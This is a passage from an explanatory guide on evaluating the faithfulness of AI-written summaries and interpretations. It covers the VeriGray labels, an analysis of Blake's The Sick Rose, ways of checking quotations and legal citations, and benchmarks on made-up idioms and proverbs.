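Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, replaced those descriptions with logical definitions and built a benchmark, VeriGray, on them. They write *D* for the source document and *E* for knowledge of the outside world, and assume that the two do not conflict. Knowledge of the language, including grammar, word meanings and ordinary usage, is assumed along with *D*, so knowing that crimson is a red does not require *E*. ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply", and ¬*s* means that *s* is false.

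| Label | Condition for a sentence *s* | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *D* does not spell out every part | 13% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | about 3% |
| Fabricated | *D* implies neither *s* nor ¬*s*, and *D* and *E* together ⊭ *s* | 12% |
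| Out-Dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together ⊨ *s* | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different meanings of the sentence or document lead to different labels | under 1% |

The small remainder is *No-Fact*, for sentences such as an offer to tell the reader more. An annotator can reach any of the labels through a short decision tree:

1. Does the sentence state a fact? If not, it is No-Fact.
2. Does the document imply it? If so, it is Explicitly-Supported when the document has an equivalent for every part, and Implicitly-Supported otherwise.
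3. Does the document contradict it? If so, it is Contradicting.
4. Does outside knowledge, added to the document, imply it? If so, it is Out-Dependent. If not, it is Fabricated.

If a sentence has more than one plausible meaning, the annotator goes through the tree once for each meaning. If the answers differ, the annotator labels the sentence Ambiguous and keeps all the answers. For example, one summary says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

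The main example of the Out-Dependent label comes from golf. An article says that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket when he got his first in 1963, and that he had six by 1986. An AI summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Under AIS, a golfer would call the summary supported, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who knew nothing about golf would call it unsupported, because the passage doesn't mention the Masters. Both can agree on VeriGray's label, because it records that the sentence needs outside knowledge and leaves open whether the summary should have used it.

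The benchmark contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences in total. Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, kept its AI summaries, and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students labelled the sentences. To label a sentence Out-Dependent, an annotator had to find the missing knowledge with a web search and cite a reliable page. This stricter procedure caught cases that FaithBench's annotators had missed. For example, one passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary gives the year as 2014. FaithBench's annotators had all labelled this consistent, though the passage never gives the date.

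The uncertain labels matter most for the better models. Only about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were Contradicting or Fabricated, but 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Whether GPT-5 counts as a faithful summariser therefore depends more on how outside knowledge is treated than on its outright errors.

### How well detectors find the labels

Ding and colleagues then tested automatic detectors. The best was GPT-5 with *retrieval* (access to web pages while judging), which reached 83.6% balanced accuracy and caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences. When DeepSeek-V3 labelled a sentence unfaithful, it was right nine times out of ten, but it caught only 21% of the unfaithful sentences, and its balanced accuracy was 60.4%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

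The figure of 83.6% leaves out the gray zone altogether, because Ding and colleagues removed the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences before calculating it. To bring the uncertain sentences back in, they introduced a *ranking loss*. It puts the labels in order of faithfulness, from Contradicting at the bottom through Fabricated, Ambiguous, Out-Dependent and Implicitly-Supported to Explicitly-Supported at the top. It then looks at every pair of sentences with different labels:

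$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs. The detector labels each sentence faithful or unfaithful. *W* is the number of pairs in which it labels only the sentence that the annotators ranked lower as faithful, and *T* is the number of ties, in which both sentences get the same label. For example, one Explicitly-Supported, one Out-Dependent and one Fabricated sentence form three pairs. A detector that labels only the Explicitly-Supported sentence as faithful gets two pairs right and ties on the third, so its loss is ½ ÷ 3, or about 17%.

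A detector with only two verdicts cannot avoid ties. Given VeriGray's label shares, one that separated supported sentences from all the others without a single mistake would still have a loss of roughly 18%, and one that gave every sentence the same verdict would have 50%. GPT-5 with retrieval scored 31.9%, a little over halfway from the second of these detectors to the first. (Neither marks the lowest possible loss. A detector that passed only the Explicitly-Supported sentences, again without a mistake, would get down to about 9%.)

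When Ding and colleagues asked the models for the exact label, every model missed most of the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. The models usually labelled Out-Dependent sentences as supported, likely because a model can use what it learned in training about green jackets without detecting that it has done so. Retrieval made GPT-5's Out-Dependent labels more precise but did not help it find more of these sentences, even though it searched the pages that the annotators had saved for that label.

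Detectors are more useful for plain paraphrase. If GPT-5 with retrieval approved only the sentences it labelled Explicitly-Supported, it could cover more than 60% of the material with an error rate below 4%. A person judging a long reading of a poem could reasonably let a model approve the paraphrases and spend their own time on everything else.

### Ten claims about the rose

Suppose a chatbot's reading of *The Sick Rose* splits into these ten claims, with the published poem as *D*:

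| | Claim | VeriGray label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The speaker tells a rose that it is sick. | Explicitly-Supported |
| 2 | The worm is invisible. | Explicitly-Supported |
| 3 | The worm flies at night in a storm. | Explicitly-Supported |
| 4 | The worm has found the rose's bed. | Explicitly-Supported |
| 5 | The worm's secret love destroys the rose's life. | Explicitly-Supported |
| 6 | The poem appeared in *Songs of Experience*. | Out-Dependent |
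| 7 | Blake's draft has "her secret love". | Out-Dependent |
| 8 | The "bed / Of crimson joy" suggests sexual pleasure. | Fabricated |
| 9 | Secrecy is part of what makes the worm's love destructive. | Fabricated |
| 10 | The worm swore to set the rose free. | Fabricated |

Only claim 10 is an invention. Claims 8 and 9 are ordinary interpretation, but they meet VeriGray's definition of Fabricated because Blake's words neither logically imply them nor rule them out, and no fact about the world settles whether they are true. Softer wording would not help much, since the poem doesn't logically imply that secrecy *may* be part of the harm either. Ding and colleagues designed the label for summaries of factual passages, so the mistake is applying it to poetry.

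Ambiguous is a poor fit for claims 8 and 9, even though the poem has several meanings, because the ambiguity in VeriGray's examples is linguistic, such as what a date or a pronoun refers to. If symbolic meaning counted too, the reading of the rose as a prostitute would also be Ambiguous, and the label wouldn't show which reading is better. An annotator could search the web and find a study guide that connects the worm's love with shame, but this would prove only that the guide's author reads the poem that way. Treating publication as proof would mean accepting weak readings that are in print and rejecting good new ones.

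The same ten claims can receive very different scores:

| Support rule | Claims that earn credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the poem counts | 1–5 | 50% |
| Half credit for related evidence in the poem | 1–5, and half each for 8 and 9 | 60% |
| The poem and outside knowledge count | 1–7 | 70% |
| As above, with interpretive claims removed first | 1–7, out of eight | 87.5% |
| The poem, outside knowledge and reasonable inference count | 1–9 | 90% |
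| Every claim must pass | None, because claim 10 fails | 0% |

Researchers use versions of all these rules. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical answers, the judge may use only the quotation that a claim cites. *AgenticSum* (2026), also medical, is stricter and rejects any statement that requires inference, which would exclude George Harrison's age. *WinSyn* (2026), for business documents, gives the half credit and also accepts common knowledge as supported. A score of 70% or 90% means little unless readers know which rule produced it, even though each rule is reasonable for its purpose.

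The effect is just as large on real material. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Augnito, used a model to judge AI-written notes on 100 conversations between doctors and patients. The measured hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge had to reject anything not directly stated, and 9.1% when it could accept reasonable medical inferences and consult a medical knowledge base. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

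Those figures are good evidence against the literal rule but weaker evidence for its replacement. Two judges can have nearly the same average and still object to different claims. Vachhani and colleagues also changed the instructions and added the knowledge base at the same time, so nobody can tell which change caused the result. The crucial boundary, between "inference" and "speculated overreach", also remains vague. Their example of overreach is a note that records a family history of diabetes after the patient has said there is none, which is a plain contradiction. A diagnosis that the symptoms only faintly suggest would be harder to classify, as would a thinly supported reading of Blake.

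### A separate class for interpretive claims

Readings of poems, scripture or law need one more label, *Interpretive*. This label is a proposal, though most of its parts come from recent work. It would apply to any claim about meaning that the text and outside knowledge neither imply nor contradict, and for which the reading offers evidence under a declared frame. The judge would grade the strength of that evidence rather than require proof.

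*Traceable Scholarship* (Jing, 2026) offers the closest existing model, separating "source-dependent" claims from "synthetic interpretive" ones. The claim that Kant divides humankind into races in a given text is source-dependent, so the writer must give the reader an edition and a page. The claim that Kant's universal history is in structural tension with his racial classification is synthetic, so the writer must connect several passages, explain the inference, say how strong the evidence is, and show where counterexamples limit the claim.

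Jing tried this on a searchable 29-volume edition of Kant. Kant's mature essays gave the strongest evidence, lecture notes gave weaker support, and scattered remarks about non-Western philosophy were too thin for a strong claim. The result was a more modest judgement that the tension is real but the texts do not directly state a system of exclusion. Both the stronger and the weaker judgement would have been labelled Fabricated under VeriGray, so its labels could not have recorded that change.

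In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) also suggest replacing the choice between supported and unsupported with labels for how a source supports a statement, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or deduction that needs an extra assumption. The last kind needs careful checking, because almost any inference becomes a deduction once someone adds the right assumption. Claim 9, for example, would follow from the poem if every trait of a destructive lover contributed to the destruction. That assumption is a doubtful rule of reading, so it belongs in the declared frame, where others can reject it, and not in *E* with facts like the colour of a golfer's jacket.

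Razeghi (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, asks that any AI reading declare its frame, keep defensible alternatives in view, and let readers find the supporting passages. Those demands can serve as conditions for entering the class, and the grades might then work like this:

- **Strong:** several details support the claim, and no rival explains them as well. Claim 8 qualifies. A flower bed and red petals would explain "bed" and "crimson", but they do not explain "joy" or the worm's "love".
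- **Moderate:** the evidence is real, but a serious rival accounts for about as much. Claim 9 belongs here, since the possessive lover is such a rival.
- **Weak:** the claim relies on a stray detail, or leaves much of the text unexplained, as the prostitute reading does.

A claim with no evidence at all does not belong in the class. If the chatbot presents it as the poem's own meaning, the label is Fabricated. An invented event, such as claim 10, is also Fabricated, because it is a false claim about the text however symbolic it sounds. Without these conditions, a chatbot could excuse any invention by calling it an interpretation.

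A claim's confidence should be labelled separately. In *When Interpretations Persist* (2026), a study of AI assistants that track what a person is looking at, annotators answer separate questions about whether a description contains unsupported content, contradicts the evidence, or is more certain than the evidence allows. "Secrecy alone destroys the rose" rests on the same words of Blake's as claim 9, but it should be labelled overcertain.

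The judge should then report the factual claims and the interpretations side by side. For the reading above, the judge would report seven of the eight factual claims as supported and one as invented, and would rate one interpretation strong and the other moderate. A single percentage would hide the invented claim, and people who average the results would tend to forgive it.

Annotators will agree less on the three grades than on logical implication, which is a fairly firm test, because "about as much" is open to judgement. FaithBench suggests that trained people will often differ over the middle grades. Sarkar and colleagues would keep only the categories that annotators can reliably tell apart, but they have not yet tested their own list this way. Jing concedes that a single case cannot replace evaluation by others. Before anyone builds a benchmark on the three grades, several readers should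 grade the same claims independently. If they cannot separate moderate from weak, two grades would be better.

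## Checking quotations and cited sources

Anyone can expose the line about swearing by dawn by reading Blake's eight lines. Checking takes longer when a reading cites a novel, a collection of scripture or forty court decisions. The errors also become harder to see, because a chatbot that has the right source can still misquote it, or quote it accurately in support of something it does not show. A judge can work through five questions, starting with the ones that are quickest to answer:

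1. Does the source exist? Look for it in a record that the chatbot did not produce, such as a library catalogue or a court database.
2. Does the quoted wording occur in it? Search the stated edition.
3. Does the reading name the right speaker, author or court? "To thine own self be true" is Polonius's advice in *Hamlet*, not the prince's. A sentence in a court decision may come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's summary of an argument it then rejects.
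4. Does the context bear the use made of the words? Othello's "Perdition catch my soul" passes the first three checks and fails here as evidence of jealousy.
5. Did the writer leave out contrary evidence? Look for passages that count against the claim, including passages in later sources.

Software handles the first two questions well and can help with the third, but the last two still need a careful reader. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, divides the work in much the same way for lawyers. The article comes from the Free Law Project, a non-profit whose free lookup tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks warns that the tool shows only that a case exists, and that someone must still read it to learn whether it supports the point.

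### Matching the words

The simplest test of a quotation is an exact search, but it rejects many honest quotations because editions differ in spelling and punctuation. *Fuzzy matching* accepts a quotation that is close enough to the source. One common measure counts the single-character changes *d* needed to turn the quotation *q* into the source passage *t*, and divides by the length of the longer one:

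$$\text{similarity}(q,t) = 1 - \frac{d(q,t)}{\max(|q|,|t|)}$$

The checker then accepts anything above a chosen cut-off. Two quotations from *The Sick Rose* show the difficulty:

| Quotation | Text of the stated edition | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "O Rose, thou art sick!" | "O Rose thou art sick." | 90.9% |
| "And her dark secret love" | "And his dark secret love" | 91.7% |

The first quotation differs only in an editor's punctuation, while the second gives the love to a different person. With a cut-off of 91%, the checker wrongly flags the first and misses the second. No cut-off can catch the second without also flagging the first, because the harmless variant has the lower score. The problem is worse with longer quotations, since dropping "not" from a 200-character sentence reverses its meaning but still gives a score of 98%.

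A better method is to *normalise* both texts first, by removing differences that don't matter, and then require an exact match. Once capitals and punctuation are gone, the two versions of Blake's opening line are identical, and "her" still differs from "his". But deciding which differences don't matter can be difficult. The Quran circulates in two Arabic spellings, one used in printed copies and another that most language software is designed for. Elnawasany (2026), in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, built a list of 2,290 word pairs to convert one into the other, and added rules for the remaining letters. After conversion, the two spellings matched exactly for 90.9% of the 6,236 verses, so an exact search would still wrongly flag the other 567.

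Elnawasany's program also removes the marks that show Arabic vowels. This prevents false alarms but hides any error in those marks, which can change the meaning of a verse.

The same program can match a misquotation of one verse to another verse. Verse 112:1 ends with *ahad*, "one". If someone says *wahid* instead, which also means "one", the program searches for a verse containing all the spoken words, in any order, and finds them in verse 6:19. Both of the program's failures in 124 tests happened this way.

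Quotations with ellipses need their own rule. *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of medical answers, accepts a shortened quotation if its fragments all occur in the source in their original order. It ignores fragments of fewer than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. Under this rule, "The invisible worm … Does thy life destroy" is a faithful quotation of Blake, although in the poem it is the worm's "dark secret love" that destroys the rose's life. "And his dark … vow … Does thy life destroy" would also pass, because the invented word "vow" is too short to be checked. This matters little for medical guidelines, where most of the models hardly used ellipses. For poetry, a checker should look up every fragment, and a person should read the omitted text.

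With translations, the checker has to know which one the writer used, since two good translations may share few words. If the chatbot translated the passage itself, there may be nothing to match it against, and someone who reads the original has to compare the meaning. The choice of characters to strip can also cause errors. Translators of the Quran often add explanatory words in brackets, and *Visual Sanad* (2026), a test built from English quotations of the Quran, mistakenly deleted those words along with the brackets in early drafts. Its main subject is the third question. It gives a model a genuine quotation and a verse number, and the model has to judge whether the two belong together. Wording alone can't always settle that for a short quotation, because by Elnawasany's count, 88 verses open with "O you who believe".

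### Court filings

Courts have produced the largest public record of failed citation checks, because opposing lawyers look up each other's sources and judges publish what they find. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the false citations instead of correcting them. The first check requires an independent record because a chatbot can fabricate the text of a source as well as its citation.

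Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions of this kind from around the world. Three of its labels correspond roughly to the checks above. In most entries, *fabricated* means that the source does not exist, *false quotes* means that the source does not contain the quoted words, and *misrepresented* means that a real source does not support the point it is cited for. A fourth label, *outdated advice*, covers decisions that a later court has overturned. One filing can have several labels. *Mata*, for example, has ten counts of fabricated case law, one of false quotes and seven of misrepresentation. Charlotin records five false quotes and no fabricated case in *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, a January 2026 entry, so a search for nonexistent cases would have found nothing wrong.

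A decision by the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) shows the difference between these errors. In April 2025 the court examined a motion about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The motion attributed to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* a sentence stating that a party cannot decide on its own to halt discovery. *Deutsch* is a real case, but it concerned an arrest warrant for contempt, and the judge could not find the quoted sentence in any case. The motion also cited *Terramar*, another real case, on remedies in discovery, but that decision did not involve discovery.

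Removing a false quotation may not remove the false claim. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, another Delaware case, complained of fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but described the cases just as inaccurately. A program that searches only for text inside quotation marks would have scored the corrected version as an improvement.

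Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. Accusations by the other side are not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Charlotin leaves out fake citations with no apparent connection to AI and errors that no court noticed. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not establish whether the brief contained any invented material, but Charlotin's automated checker found at least two instances.

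The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the quarterly numbers have fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

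That may be true of invented cases, but the database is weak evidence about subtler errors. It doesn't count the filings that courts checked and found sound, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate, and it over-represents errors that are easy to prove. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025, and anyone can find these with a search. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or misstatements of law. A fall in the database's total could therefore mean either that there are fewer errors or that courts are less likely to catch them.

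Direct tests of legal research tools avoid this problem, because the testers check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the best-known figures, from Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination Free?* (2025), which found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that look up real legal documents before answering. Their definition covers false statements of law and citations that do not support the point, so these are not rates of invented cases. The tools have also changed since. Hicks describes newer tests of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside or conceded points unnecessarily. Harvey tested a different task, so its results can't show whether the earlier rates have fallen.

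### Misquoted scripture

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that measured how well software can check quotations from the Quran and from *hadith*, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. The organizers asked six models 251 questions in Arabic and told the models to cite evidence. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every intended quotation as correct or incorrect, and supplied the right text where there was one.

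The models, mostly small ones, differed enormously. ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic, quoted 84% of its verses and 59% of its hadith correctly. Llama-3.1-8B managed 5% and under 1%. Larger and newer models may do much better, but the competition was mainly about the checkers. Teams built systems for three tasks, and the organisers compared each with a baseline that gives the same answer every time:

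| Task | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Find the quotations in an answer | 90.1% | 36.2%, for finding none |
| Decide whether each one is correct | 89.8% | 70.0%, for calling all of them correct |
| Supply the correct text | 68.2% | 67.5%, for calling every error beyond repair |

(The first row is an F1 score, which penalises both missed text and text marked by mistake. The others are plain accuracy.)

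The best system for correcting quotations barely outperformed a baseline that makes no corrections, and the runner-up did worse than that baseline. This is partly because about two-thirds of the faulty quotations had no valid correction. A checker that always offers the nearest real verse will therefore often supply a source for something the model made up, and the reader may conclude that the model only got a word wrong. When a quotation has no valid correction, it is safer to report that no match exists.

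A checker can also decline to answer. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin combined seven sets of model outputs for the correction task and withheld an answer wherever the outputs disagreed too much. The system withheld answers for 44% of the quotations and reached 94% accuracy on the rest. These results come from the competition's development data, not the final test, so they may not hold elsewhere. Still, they suggest that disagreement between checkers can help identify which quotations a person should look up.

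The 2025 competition ignored verse numbers and the names of those who transmitted a hadith, so a system could score full marks without identifying where the words came from. A search for the wording alone would miss fabrications such as a genuine saying with an invented chain of transmission. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* announces a second edition for 2026 that treats the verse, the text of the hadith, its chain of transmission and its claimed source as separate items, and adds a task on relevance.

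### "Not shown" and "not supportable"

A quotation can be genuine and relevant but too short to prove the claim beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* measured how often this happens. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, using sections of four medical guidelines, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the judge found full support for 75.6% of claims.

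Most of the shortfall came from added details. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose, but contained nothing about the twelfth week.

The researchers then had a model look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that each system had read. Adding what it found raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. So for nearly half its claims, Claude Opus 5 had read adequate evidence but failed to show it. The instructions were part of the problem, because most models improved when the prompt explicitly required the quotations to cover every point.

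A judge who finds an inadequate quotation should therefore search the source before calling the claim unsupported. A claim that is "not shown" needs a better quotation, while one that is "not supportable" has no adequate evidence in the source. If a chatbot says that Blake's worm loves in secret and quotes only "The invisible worm", the judge can supply "dark secret love" and keep the claim, while noting that the chatbot failed to quote those words.

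Searching for evidence to rescue a claim is riskier when the claim is an interpretation. A judge can check whether a guideline mentions the twelfth week, but someone who searches a long poem for signs of a secret brotherhood will find some, as Rossetti did in Dante. For an interpretive claim, the judge has to search just as hard for evidence against it.

### What the quotations leave out

A chatbot might call *The Sick Rose* a celebration of love and quote "crimson joy" and "love" as evidence. The poem exists, it contains both phrases, and they describe the rose's bed and the worm's feeling, but the reading leaves out "sick" and "destroy". Anyone who checks the context will notice the omission in such a short poem. But the passage that contradicts a reading of a novel may come 300 pages after the one quoted, and a judge who reads only a page on either side of each quotation will miss it.

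The first four checks share this weakness because they begin with what the writer chose to quote. A writer who picks only favourable passages and copies them carefully will pass all four. Adding more quotations does not help and may make a one-sided reading look thorough. The historical report that Jing imagined would also pass, because its citations are genuine even though it neglects counterevidence.

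To catch selective quotation, a judge has to start from the source. One way is to write down the strongest opposing claim, in this case that the poem shows love as destructive, and look just as hard for support for it. Lawyers can do part of this work with a *citator*, an index of how later courts have treated a decision. A citator can show that a real, accurately quoted case is no longer good law, but it can't show that a brief omitted an inconvenient case, or settle whether that case conflicts with the writer's reading of a statute.

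How thorough a search can be depends on the source. The judge can read all of a poem or a contract and state that it contains nothing else on the point. Finding every relevant passage in a long novel is harder, and nobody can read all the case law or all the commentary on a verse. When the search is incomplete, the judge should report which records they searched and what they looked for, and say that they found no contrary evidence, not that none exists.

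## Judging explanations of idioms, proverbs and metaphors

In April 2025 people discovered that they could make up a saying, type it into Google with the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation. The explanations came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to the overview, it means that someone who has fallen for a trick once is unlikely to fall for it again.

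That answer was wrong to claim that the saying exists, but its reading of the words is fair. "Lick" can mean "defeat", and "Once bitten, twice shy" makes a similar point. The words could also mean that the badger bites, so nobody gets a second lick. Even Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, which mocked the answer, called it a "logical attempt".

Some overviews also invented a history. One gave "never throw a poodle at a pig" a biblical origin, according to a WIRED article quoted in Zwicky's *Hallucinated proverbs*. Another traced "peanut butter platform heels" to an experiment on making diamonds from peanut butter, Tangermann reports in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*. For "milk the thunder", an overview cited a real page on English phrases, according to Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*. The page explained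 "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned milking thunder.

Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) printed Google's defence that these were "false premise" searches, and that its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. This is a reasonable defence of trying to find a meaning, but it does not excuse claiming that the saying exists, because a system that finds nothing can report that. Android Authority noticed that the same results page reported no matches for the exact phrase. ChatGPT-4o handled the badger saying better, according to an article on Magzter. It replied that the phrase was not a common one, suggested a few meanings based on similar idioms, and asked for more information. Google said in 2025 that it had limited overviews on such searches, but Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews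 For No Search Results & Typos* (2026) found that they still often appear when no page matches. Some overviews now suggest that the query was a typo.

Sarkar (2025) offers a more ambitious defence in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, an essay about earlier blunders such as the advice to eat one small rock a day. Sarkar argues that an absurd answer can be the correct one, because the person asking already knows the truth and wants something funny to share. That is probably true of most people who asked about the badger, but a learner of English who meets an odd phrase wants to know whether it is real. Sarkar concedes that subtler absurdities can mislead people who lack the background to notice them. A fake proverb is harder to spot than bad advice about eating rocks, because many real idioms are just as strange.

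It is difficult to show that a saying does not exist. In a 2024 *Zits* comic strip, the teenager Jeremy tries to introduce an idiom of his own, "had the radish". Zwicky reports that Wolfgang Mieder, a scholar of proverbs, recognised it as something people in Vermont say of a thing that is done for. A missing dictionary entry therefore supports "I found no record of this", but not "nobody says this". Invented sayings can also leave records. When Zwicky searched for "a loose dog won't surf", an example from the WIRED article, the AI overview cited that article and called the phrase an idiom invented by AI Overviews. A judge therefore needs evidence that people use a phrase, not just pages that discuss it.

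### Looking up a meaning and working one out

Idioms and proverbs have conventional meanings. Nobody could work out from the words alone that "kick the bucket" means "die", but anyone can look it up in a dictionary. Because VeriGray assumes knowledge of ordinary usage, "He died" would count as supported by "He kicked the bucket". A saying may have more than one conventional meaning. Some people use "A rolling stone gathers no moss" to praise restlessness and others to warn against it, so readers need the context to tell which is meant.

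A fresh metaphor has no dictionary entry to check an explanation against. *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines metaphor as comparing a *topic* with a *vehicle* to express an opinion or feeling about the topic or make it easier to understand. In one of its examples, "a sunken ship of a movie", the movie is the topic and the ship is the vehicle. An explanation could say that the film is a complete failure, or that nobody can rescue it now. Both take something true of sunken ships and apply it sensibly to a film. "The film hides a treasure" also starts from something true of some sunken ships, but it would be a weak reading unless the reviewer found something to praise. "The studio went bankrupt" adds a factual claim that the metaphor gives no evidence for.

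### Real and fake sayings in Persian

*FFE-Hallu*, a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, tests whether models can identify which sayings exist. It appeared in January 2026 and has 600 items, 200 for each of three tasks.

In the first task, a model receives a definition and must supply a real saying that fits it. One definition describes someone who feels superior to others, and the right answer is an idiom about a special thread spun separately. One model instead offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian saying. The third task asks for the Persian equivalent of an English idiom. For both tasks, native speakers marked each answer as correct, incorrect (a real saying with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (an invented saying or a word-for-word translation).

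The second task presents 200 fakes, which the researchers built in four ways. They changed one important word, so that "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" became a proverb about the sun. They reversed a meaning, turning "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" into praise of the foolish friend. They had GPT-4o write new sayings with the structure of a proverb, and others that put familiar figures or customs from Persian culture into made-up stories. Experts checked that none was in use. Each model then answered both "Is it fake?" and "Is it real?" for every fake.

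| Model | Hallucinated a saying from its definition | Accepted a fake when asked "Is it fake?" | Accepted a fake when asked "Is it real?" | Hallucinated a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 78.5% | 45% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 39.5% | 2.5% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 63% | 3.5% | 62% |
| Gemma3-27B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 72% | 76% |
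| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 37% | 4.5% | 94% |

(The first column is for dictionary definitions. The paper's appendix swaps the names of the two prompts, so the middle columns may be the wrong way round.)

GPT-4.1 did best overall, correctly answering 60.5% of the definition questions and 65% of the translation questions. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The paired questions remain useful because they reveal a weakness that neither question would reveal alone. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself on 61.5% of the fakes by giving the same yes-or-no answer to both questions. Its 3.5% in the "Is it real?" column is therefore due more to the question than to its knowledge of Persian. Gemma3-27B was fairly consistent, but only because it usually accepted the fakes. Reversed meanings and imitated structures were generally harder for models to reject than changed words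 and invented cultural references.

Every item in the detection task is fake, which is a serious gap. A model that rejected all Persian proverbs would get a perfect score, so the results don't measure how often a model would dismiss a rare but genuine saying like "had the radish". Mixing in the 200 real sayings from the first task would help fill the gap.

*FFE-Hallu* counts every invented expression as a hallucination, never as creativity, on the grounds that users may take it for part of the culture. That is right for these tasks, since the prompts call for an existing saying and giving an invented one amounts to falsely claiming that it exists. The rule would be wrong for a user who asks for a new proverb, or for a chatbot that offers a literal translation and labels it as one. The first task's prompt also limits the output to the expression, and the scoring has no category for admitting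 ignorance. Some of the inventions may therefore come from the demand for an answer, as the one about the badger did.

Two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the first and third tasks, using web search. Depending on the task and the model that had written the answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 58% to 76% of answers and Gemini on 65% to 79%. The human annotators agreed with each other on 83.5% to 96%. A judge can reach high agreement without being able to tell good answers from bad. The experts marked 94% of Qwen's translations as hallucinated, so a judge that labelled every translation "hallucinated" would have agreed with them 94% of the time. Gemini agreed with them on 73% of these translations and GPT-4.1 on 59%. GPT-4.1 often made the same mistake as in the badger example, taking a nonexistent saying for a real one with the wrong meaning.

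### How well models explain metaphors

A model can pass a metaphor test while barely interpreting the metaphor. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) gave seven models pairs of sentences from five collections and asked whether the first sentence, which was often metaphorical, implied the second. They then had another model rewrite the metaphors literally and repeated the test. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, did worse on the literal versions than on the originals in all five collections.

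The likely reason is that many pairs in four of the collections differ by only a word or two. For example, one pair contrasts "Came the Spring with all its blunder" with the same line ending in "splendor". The literal rewriting reduced this overlap. In the IMPLI collection, the average number of character changes between the two sentences rose from about 12 to 35, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the results more than metaphor does.

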